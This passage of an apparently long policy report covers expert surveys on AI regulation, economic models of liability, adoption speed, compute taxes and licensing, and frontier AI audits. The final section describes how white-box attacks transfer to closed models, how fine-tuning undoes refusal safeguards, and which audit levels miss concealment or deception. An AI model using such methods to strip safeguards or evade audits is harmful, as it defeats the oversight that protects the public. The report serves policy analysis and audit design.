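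The 12-point gap between economists and AI experts on the tax could also be due to chance. By the formula used above for the 2024 panel, a difference between groups of 69 and 52 people has to exceed about 17 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Two differences between these groups pass this test. Economists were 21 points less likely than AI experts to support the job guarantee and 21 points more likely to support the Manhattan Project, though the second result passes only narrowly and the weighting makes the economists' figures less precise than the formula assumes. The public differed from economists by much more, at 25 points on the compute tax and 43 on the job guarantee.

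The table can also be used to compare disagreement within a field and between fields. If two economists are picked at random, the chance that they gave different answers on the compute tax is

1 − (0.305² + 0.459² + 0.236²) = 0.64,

where the three numbers are the shares who supported it, opposed it and were unsure. For two AI experts the chance is also 64%. For one economist and one AI expert it is 65%. Knowing that two people come from different fields therefore says almost nothing about whether they will disagree about this tax. Even on the job guarantee, which divides the professions most clearly, an economist and an AI expert are no more likely to disagree than two AI experts are.

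### Support did not follow predicted effects

Economists' ranking of the six policies did not match their forecasts of the policies' effects on growth or participation. Their median forecast was that the Manhattan Project would add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in the years to 2030, compared with 0.1 for retraining and nothing for the other four, but they did not rank it first. They expected the job guarantee to raise the participation rate the most, by one percentage point, but ranked it last.

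The comparison between unemployment insurance and the compute tax is more informative, because the median economist expected neither policy to affect growth or participation, yet 62% supported the insurance and 31% supported the tax. Some economists valued the insurance for keeping incomes and society stable, whatever its effect on growth or participation. That view is partly a value judgement and partly a prediction about stability, which the researchers didn't ask them to forecast.

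The AI experts' median forecast was that the compute tax would reduce growth by 0.1 points, a worse result than the economists expected, but they were somewhat more likely than the economists to support it. The public was four times as likely as the economists to support the job guarantee, although the two groups' predictions for it were fairly close. Economists expected it to add nothing to growth and one point to participation, while the public expected it to add 0.1 points to growth and two points to participation.

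Medians can hide the relationship between individual economists' forecasts and their votes. If half of the economists thought a tax would do slight harm and half thought it would do slight good, the median could be zero even though every economist voted in line with their own forecast. Support differed widely between policies with identical medians, so forecasts of growth and participation are unlikely to explain the votes fully, but a firm conclusion would require matching each person's vote with their predictions.

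Most economists wanted retraining, but the median economist gave it only a 10% chance of becoming American policy by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was highest for the Manhattan Project, at 15%, and was 6.6% for the compute tax. Superforecasters gave all six proposals lower chances, including 1% for the compute tax.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

People may disagree about AI's effect on growth because they expect AI to improve by different amounts, or because they disagree about how the same AI would affect the economy. Cunningham (2025) argued that the first explanation was the main one. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which splits the spread in a set of forecasts into shares due to different sources.

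For the main economic outcomes, respondents gave low, middle and high forecasts. They put a 10% chance on the result falling below the low figure and a 10% chance on it exceeding the high one. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three numbers. They collected these ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they inferred the curve for everything else and treated the slow and moderate scenarios as one.

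Suppose someone picks a scenario and a forecaster at random, according to the probabilities and weights in the survey, and then draws a growth rate from that forecaster's curve. Call the growth rate Y, the scenario R and the forecaster I. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I]),

where Var is the variance, E is the average and the vertical bar means "given". In order, the four terms measure:

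- each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is fixed
- disagreement between forecasters about growth in the same scenario
- each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- disagreement between forecasters about how likely the scenarios are

Two invented pairs of forecasters illustrate this. Anna and Ben agree about AI, and both give rapid progress a 50% chance. Both expect 2% growth without rapid progress, but Anna expects 4% with it and Ben expects 8%. Carla and David agree about the economy, and both expect 2% growth without rapid progress and 6% with it, but Carla gives rapid progress a 10% chance and David gives it 90%. Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within any scenario has a variance of 1.

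Anna's and Ben's forecasts for the rapid scenario average 6%, and each is two points from that average, so their variance is 4. Their forecasts for the other scenario are identical, so the variance there is zero. The scenarios are equally likely, so the second term is the average of the two variances, 2. The third term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4, because the average growth rates in the two scenarios are four points apart. The fourth is zero because Anna and Ben agree on how likely each scenario is. The total, including the 1 for their own uncertainty, is 7.

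Carla and David agree within each scenario, so their second term is zero. Their third term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 4² = 1.44. Overall, Carla expects growth of 2.4% and David 5.6%. Each is 1.6 points from the midpoint, so the fourth term is 1.6² = 2.56, and the total is 5. The last column of the table gives the real result for the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030.

| Share of the variance | Anna and Ben | Carla and David | Economists, growth to 2030 |
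|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 14% | 20% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 29% | 0% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 57% | 29% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0% | 51% | 0.3% |

The economists resemble Anna and Ben more than Carla and David. They disagree much more about growth at a given level of AI progress (16.1% of the variance) than about the level of progress itself (0.3%). Differences between scenarios account for 5.1% in total, nearly all of it because individual economists are unsure which scenario will happen (the last two rows add up to slightly more because of rounding). Most of the variance, 78.7%, comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario. An economist's central forecast for a scenario typically differed from her colleagues' by about 0.6 percentage points of growth, while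 her own margin of uncertainty was about 1.3 points.

The economists disagreed considerably about how likely rapid AI progress was. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But this disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts, because the median economist expected rapid progress to raise growth to only 3.3% by 2030, compared with 2.5% overall. A difference of 13 percentage points in probability, multiplied by a difference of 0.8 percentage points in growth, changes the forecast by about 0.1 percentage points.

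Disagreement about the speed of AI progress could matter much more for the harms that licensing or audits aim to prevent than for GDP growth. If the chance of a serious AI incident is 1% without rapid progress and 20% with it, someone who gives rapid progress a 6.7% chance should put the overall risk at 2.3%, and someone who gives it a 20% chance should put it at 4.8%, about twice as high. The two could agree on everything except the speed of AI and still reach opposite verdicts on an expensive law. The decomposition for GDP growth may therefore not hold for catastrophic risk.

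Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured the same scenario differently, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios could have a similar effect, since economists differed widely on the odds of slow progress. The merging probably accounts for only a small part of the 16.1%, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 0.6 points apart.

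Disagreement grows over a longer period. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement among forecasters who assumed the same AI scenario accounts for 39.7% of the variance in economists' forecasts and 61.7% in AI experts' forecasts. The two professions' forecasts otherwise had a similar spread. For growth to 2030, the standard deviation was 1.49 points for economists, 1.51 for AI experts and 1.50 for both groups together. Combining the groups would have widened the spread if their views had been clearly separate.

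The exception is the long-run effect of rapid progress. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in the years to 2050, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. But AI experts were so divided that a quarter of them forecast 3.1% or less, below the median economist's forecast.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The second project follows the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who receive new forecasting questions every month. The panel consists of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. The project began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, long enough to check many of the forecasts against events.

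The first three rounds covered topics such as AI use at work, in science and in companionship. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of expert groups on every forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. The institute concluded that the four groups do not differ systematically, since chance alone would produce some significant results.

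Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results on average, so 32 is somewhat high, and it would be quite unlikely if the comparisons were independent. But the same people answered all the questions, and someone optimistic about AI in mathematics is probably optimistic about AI in medicine too, so one unusual group of respondents can produce many significant results at once. Any differences between the fields are probably small. The LEAP results are better evidence of agreement than the null results of the earlier surveys, because even the smallest LEAP group has 68 members.

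Individual experts disagreed with each other much more. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), pointed out that the question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23%. Someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will call it rapid might give the same answer.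 After this criticism the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't affect the comparison between fields, since all four groups answered the same question, but it means they agreed about how the panel would vote rather than about the probability of rapid progress.

Later rounds covered topics closer to policy, but not the merits of particular rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round, which dealt with AI's role in developing more AI. Others covered robotics, security and the economy. In the eighth, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this to happen by 2050. The highlights in the institute's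 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) treat the experts as one group, so they don't show whether economists' and computer scientists' forecasts had diverged.

That round also showed that agreement between groups doesn't make a forecast accurate. Experts and superforecasters predicted the length of the software tasks AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so most of the progress the forecasts had allowed eight months for had already happened.

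In the ninth round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, along with the chances of various catastrophes. The regulation forecasts concern political feasibility. To learn about effectiveness, the institute would need conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a serious incident by 2030 if the United States licenses frontier models and the probability if it doesn't. The difference would estimate what licensing achieves, provided that respondents treated the two futures as alike in other ways. If they didn't, an expert who thinks that governments will adopt licensing only after a disaster might assign a higher risk to the future with licensing, even if she believes that licensing works.

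Similar averages can also conceal different reasoning. In February 2026, a LEAP round repeated part of the economic survey with computer scientists as a separate group. The overall growth forecasts were close, at 3% for the computer scientists and 2.5% for the economists. But the 51 computer scientists thought rapid AI progress slightly less likely than the 54 economists did, with medians of 15% and 20%, and expected it to have a larger effect if it happened, raising growth to 5% a year by 2030 compared with the economists' 3%. The popular picture of computer scientists as believers in fast AI and economists as doubters therefore fits their estimates of the effect on growth, but not their estimates of how likely rapid progress is.

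## Economic models of AI regulation

Most AI policies are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so economists often use formal models to compare them. They begin by identifying the market failure, the reason people pursuing their own interests produce a bad result overall. With AI it is usually an externality, a harm to people outside a transaction. For example, a company that sells a chatbot earns money from its customers but doesn't bear the losses when some of them use it to defraud other people. Economists then specify what society should maximise, typically total benefits minus total losses, and work out which tax, rule or legal duty brings private decisions closest to that maximum.

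A model's conclusions follow logically from its assumptions, and economists reach opposite conclusions about AI because they choose different assumptions. In one case below, three economists reversed their advice when they changed their assumptions.

### Regulation before harm or liability after it

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that whether a government should regulate a risky activity in advance or make injurers pay afterwards depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, can pay for any damage it causes, and is likely to be sued for it. Regulation works better when those conditions fail.

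AI developers meet some of these conditions. They know far more than a regulator about how they trained a model and what their own tests found, although they too are often unsure what a new model can do. Liability also costs little to administer if accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm occurs, while every developer covered by an audit rule pays for an audit every year.

The case for liability is weaker because few companies could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that the MIT panel considered. Insurance could cover part of the shortfall, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) report in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. They add that victims may struggle to link harm to a particular developer or model. People who sued Clearview AI knew which company had copied their photographs, but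 a voter who believed an anonymous deepfake probably does not know whose model produced it.

An example shows how these weaknesses combine. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only 1% × 50% × $20 billion, or $100 million. A precaution that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would reduce expected damage by $500 million a year but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about profit would not take it.

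A regulator that knew about the precaution could order it. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) assumes that regulators know too little about risk and that injurers sometimes escape paying. Under these assumptions, neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and using both is generally better than using either alone. For AI, this supports relying on liability for limited harms where it is clear who is responsible, such as accounting software that miscalculates a client's taxes, and adding regulation where the damage could exceed the developer's assets.

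### When slow adoption is best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might be very harmful. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a random time, after 20 years on average. It damages every sector that uses the technology, and half of those sectors cannot go back to the old technology. The damage is greater if the new technology has become more capable by then. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

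A sector should switch to the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. The product μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. In it, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is a trapped sector's total loss from then on, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage, δ, exceeds its output. g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one.

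Acemoglu and Lensman set the old technology's growth at 2% a year and the discount rate at 4%. The best path takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector if it grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. After 30 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen from 20% to about 5%. By their formula, about 29% of sectors should then be using the new technology if it grows at 2.6%, but only about 14% if it grows at 3.8%.

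A better technology should therefore spread more slowly, because the damage grows along with the technology. The formula divides one year's damage by ρ − g_N to get a lifetime total, which multiplies the damage by about 71 when growth is 2.6% and by 500 when it is 3.8%. Delay also forgoes relatively little of the technology's benefit at 3.8% growth, because most of that benefit lies far in the future.

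The result is sensitive to the discount rate, which is not a property of AI. Raising the rate from 4% to 6% in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, shortens the time to full adoption to about 31 years for the slower-growing technology and about 24 years for the faster-growing one, which is now fully adopted first. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up optimal adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

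Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they count only the harm to themselves. A tax on using it can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. A single rate slows adoption everywhere but can't change which sectors adopt first. That is a problem if the most harmful use is also among the most profitable, and Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media as a possible case. A temporary ban on the most harmful uses can then work better than a single-rate tax. These remedies apply to whoever uses the technology, so they resemble the EU's rules for high-risk uses more than a licence to develop frontier models.

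The case for waiting also depends on how society learns about the technology's dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology, arguing that many misuses become apparent without widespread adoption. Taken literally, this assumption implies that 30 years without a disaster would be equally strong evidence of safety even if nobody had used the technology.

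Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn from real-world use. Faster adoption is then generally better, because harms come to light sooner and people can respond to them. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without putting AI on the market.

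Those examples are plausible, since a laboratory test would reveal little about what chatbots do to a generation of pupils. The argument is weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because real-world use might reveal the danger only by causing an epidemic. The argument also holds only if people can undo what they have tried, as Guerreiro and colleagues point out. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools to make the opposite point, suggesting that schools may find it impossible to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less. Evidence on whether schools could give them up would help to decide between the two models for that harm.

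### Testing, approval and liability

Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) model a regulator who can choose how to learn about an AI product. The developer has finished the product and can either release it to everyone at once or first try it on a limited group, which they call beta testing. After seeing the test results, the developer releases the product to everyone or withdraws it.

Let u be the net benefit to each user, h the expected harm that one person's use does to each member of the public, and N the size of the population. Releasing the product is good for society if

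u ≥ (N + χ)h

where χ is 1 if the developer suffers the harm as everyone else does, and 0 if it doesn't. Without regulation, the developer compares u only with χh, its own share, and releases products that do more harm than good.

Making the developer pay for all harm to the public would make it count that harm when deciding whether to release a product. If the developer and the regulator agree about the expected harm, this leads to the right decision. But they can reach different decisions if the developer honestly believes its product is safer than the regulator thinks. Suppose a release would bring $1 billion of benefits, and the only danger is an accident costing $50 billion. A regulator who puts the chance of an accident at 5% expects $2.5 billion of damage and would prevent the release. A developer who puts it at 1% expects to pay $0.5 billion and goes ahead, even though it could afford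 to pay for the full damage.

A tax on expected harm could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate their worries to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a policy that does not depend on knowing what the developer believes. The regulator requires a limited test when uncertainty is high, then approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The researchers cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a voluntary example of such a test.

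This is close to an argument for licensing, but it depends on using the regulator's beliefs to measure society's welfare. If the developer in the example is right about the 1%, blocking the release wastes $0.5 billion of expected benefit. The model also assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator, so it leaves out regulators who are too relaxed. Testing is useful only if a release is reversible. If it isn't, the regulator in the model has to permit or forbid the product on existing evidence.

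In an earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that regulatory approval was not enough, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best result even if developers could not pay for all the harm. They also saw it as an advantage that developers would not need permission to release a product. In 2026 they instead concluded that testing followed by approval reaches the best result and that liability generally does not.

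The 2023 and 2026 models differ in two assumptions. In the 2023 model, developers share the regulator's beliefs but choose how novel, and therefore how risky, to make their algorithms. Approval at the end comes too late to influence that choice properly. In the 2026 model, the algorithm already exists and the developer may be overconfident about it. Someone who worries mainly about what companies choose to build therefore has reason to prefer the 2023 advice, while the 2026 advice better suits a concern about overconfidence.

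Other recent models mostly deal with parts of these policies. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies limits on use that a regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Guerreiro and colleagues say such limits are the safest choice when the regulator doesn't know how firms learn. They also list 2026 papers on liability for catastrophes, on the EU's testing schemes and on regulation when countries compete. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) focus on the pace of development.

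### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, set aside the choice of instrument and asked when society should stop using a technology that brings rapid growth but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, running the AI for T years raises consumption per person from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. The chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. It is worth continuing as long as

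δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because American estimates value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

As people get richer, v(c) rises because they have more to lose by dying and each extra dollar matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

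Suppose that AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society should then continue until v(c) reaches 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. With today's consumption set to 1, the calculation for two values of γ is as follows:

- If γ is 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means that consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
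- If γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise in consumption of 57%. This takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4%.

The table adds γ = 3, which Jones also calculated, and γ = 1.5, for which his formula gives an intermediate result.

| Curvature γ | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of AI growth | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
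| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

All four rows describe the same AI, with the same yearly danger and value of life today. Two economists who agreed on those figures could still differ more than tenfold in the risk they would accept.

The difference remains even if growth is faster. If γ is 2, utility in this model is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never reach 7, however rich people become. Even for unlimited consumption, society should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. If γ is 1, utility has no upper limit, and a large enough gain could justify almost any risk. Jones finds one important exception. Large risks can be acceptable even when γ is high if AI also leads to medical advances that make people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value in the way that extra consumption does.

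The yearly risk matters as much as the curvature. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v(c) of 6, so society should not start, whatever the value of γ. Jones describes his two risk figures as "completely made up" and offers them as illustrations.

The simple model also leaves out growth from other sources, so giving up AI means consumption never rises again. This makes AI look more attractive than it would in an economy that grows without it. An online extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, considers variations on the model, including pauses. Its author reported in August 2025 that a coding error had hidden cases in which pausing is the best decision.

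In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much society should spend to reduce the danger from AI. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% was justified, even with no weight given to future generations.

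Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion by standard cost-benefit analysis. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes whether or not they accept longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

Jones's calculation depends heavily on how effectively the money reduces the risk. The 5% is the value of removing the whole risk. If a programme removed only a tenth of it, spending more than 0.5% of GDP a year would not be worthwhile, and audits that removed none of it would not justify any spending. Jones's figures therefore concern p and L, the probability and size of the loss in the earlier formula for the value of audits. They provide no evidence about r, the share of the risk that a policy removes.

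### A compute tax or a compute cap

A government could reduce the computing power used for AI by taxing it or capping it. With perfect information, the two would be equivalent, because for every cap there is a tax that leads companies to use the same amount. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that they differ when the regulator doesn't know what the restriction will cost companies.

Suppose the regulator expects the last unit of compute to be worth 100 − Q to developers, where Q is the total they use, and the harm from each extra unit rises slowly, at 0.25Q. The two are equal at Q = 80, so the regulator can set a cap of 80 or a tax of 20 per unit. If the last unit turns out to be worth 120 − Q, the best total is 96. The cap holds developers at 80, while the tax lets them expand to 100. The regulator's mistake reduces the net benefit to society by 160 under the cap and by 10 under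 the tax.

If marginal harm rises steeply, at 4Q, where Q is the amount of compute, the regulator sets either a cap of 20 or a tax of 80. If compute then turns out to be worth more than the regulator expected, the best amount is 24. Developers stay at 20 under the cap but use 40 under the tax, so the regulator's mistake causes a loss of 40 under the cap and 640 under the tax.

In general, the expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

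σ²(b − m)/(2b²)

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value of compute, b is how steeply that value falls as developers use more, and m is how steeply the harm rises. The tax is better if b is larger than m, and the cap is better if m is larger. Uncertainty about the overall level of harm doesn't favour either of them, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about value.

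A cap on compute makes most sense if danger increases sharply past a certain level, for instance because only very large training runs produce models that can attack power grids. A tax is better if each additional data centre does about as much harm as the last, as might be true of job losses. The tax in the economic survey would do little about a single dangerous training run, because a company could cut its other uses of AI and still train the same model.

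If developers need less and less compute to reach a dangerous capability, the harm curve keeps moving, and a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or raising the tax.

### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Economists often object that licensing protects the companies that already have licences. Much of the cost of applying is the same for large and small firms. An application that costs $20 million in tests and legal advice would take 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Some potential competitors never enter the market, and customers pay higher prices for products that improve more slowly. The established companies also have the staff and the motive to influence the rules in their favour, which is known as regulatory capture. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that capture is a significant risk and that high compliance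 costs could stifle innovation, although their own model favours approval before release.

People who think that AI's worst harms are irreversible can accept all of this and still support licensing, because a government can repeal a bad licensing law and let competitors in, but it can't undo an epidemic. Suppose that licensing costs consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices for ten years, or $50 billion in total. It would pay for itself if it cut the probability of a $2 trillion catastrophe over those ten years by 2.5 percentage points. If a company could limit the damage to $10 billion by withdrawing the dangerous model, licensing wouldn't pay for itself even if it were certain to prevent one such accident.

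Licensing can also be hard to reverse, which weakens this reply. Companies that profit from a licence will lobby to keep it, and the cost to consumers may continue long after the danger has passed. Exempting small developers, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold for audits, makes entry easier, but it also lets a small company with a dangerous model escape the rule. The exemption is therefore safest if dangerous models remain expensive to build.

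Rules set in advance can encourage new companies to enter a market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider an economy in which courts make mistakes, so the risk of losing a lawsuit can keep even a careful firm out of the market. More firms may enter if the state sets a safety standard and reduces or removes penalties for firms that meet it. This protection would matter most to a start-up that a single lawsuit could bankrupt, but only if the standard costs less to meet than the insurance it replaces. California's rules, under which an audit can reduce a developer's liability, work on a similar principle.

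### The numbers behind the models

A model can show that an argument is incomplete. Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, for example, shows that AI's expected rapid growth is not a sufficient reason for society to adopt it quickly. Deciding how quickly to adopt it requires numbers, and few of the important ones come from measurement.

The value of a year of life is the best supported of Jones's inputs, since governments already use such values to assess safety rules. He has no such basis for the yearly risk of extinction, and he told Stanford's business school that he could not give the exact amount society should spend (Gilson, 2026). Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the median answer in a survey of AI experts to get their 20% chance of disaster, so as to include harms short of extinction. They simply assumed that half of all sectors would be unable to switch back and that damage would range from one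 to five times a sector's output. They acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about such values.

Nobody can observe the frequency of extinction, but researchers could count how many serious failures developers discover in limited tests and how many emerge only after release. A high share discovered in tests would support the test-then-approve policy of Guerreiro and colleagues, while a low share would support Gans's claim that regulators have to learn from use, at least for reversible harms. The incident reports that Illinois will require from 2027 could supply part of that count.

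## Technical tests of audits and compute limits

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend testing AI products and then approving or withdrawing them, which works only if the tests can distinguish dangerous products from safe ones. Computer scientists usually begin by checking whether an instrument measures or limits what it is meant to. They ask which problems an auditor could find with the access the developer allows, and whether the models above a compute threshold are the dangerous ones. They disagree about the answers, especially for thresholds.

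### What an auditor can see

An auditor with "black-box" access can only send queries to a model and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with two deeper kinds of access. "White-box" access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a query). "Outside-the-box" access covers company records, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

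| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run standard tests and try to provoke harmful answers | Failures that nobody thought to look for |
| Model internals | Design stronger attacks, study how the model represents information, retrain it to bring out dormant capabilities | How the developer chose its data and made its decisions |
| Company records | Check the training data, safety documents and internal tests | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also test it |

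An auditor who tests a finite number of queries can find failures but can't prove that there are none. Suppose a model fails on a share f of all queries. The chance that n randomly chosen queries all get safe answers is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. After 10,000 safe answers, the auditor can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 0.03%. That would still allow 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Attackers don't choose queries at random, so they may find failures far more often than the average user does.

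White-box access makes the search less random because an auditor can calculate which changes to a query push the model towards a harmful answer. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 began as white-box attacks on open models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples, to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and researchers have almost entirely undone such safeguards by fine-tuning on a few harmful examples.

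Company records can reveal problems that are hard to detect in a model's answers. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also use records to see which tests the developer has already run.

Some researchers value queries more highly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides evidence about how the system behaves, whatever the model's design. This is compatible with wanting more access for high-risk models. Developers' main objection to deeper access is that it could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run tests remotely without being able to copy the weights. They acknowledge that building a remote system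 that is both flexible and secure is an unsolved research problem.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The paper's cost figures are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
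|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; mainly queries | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2 | Several months; some internals, records and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed models, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; expected by mid-2026 |
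| AAL-3 | Several years; full internals and records | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year; possibly 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; also hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

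The 2027 dates depend on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 for the leading developers. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, and many had no more access than an ordinary customer.

By these estimates, auditors' fees are a weak objection to mandatory audits. Even $600,000 is 0.12% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that the Illinois audit requirement covers, although staff time and delayed releases could cost much more. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they might gain from wider auditing, but they are also well placed to know what current audits miss.

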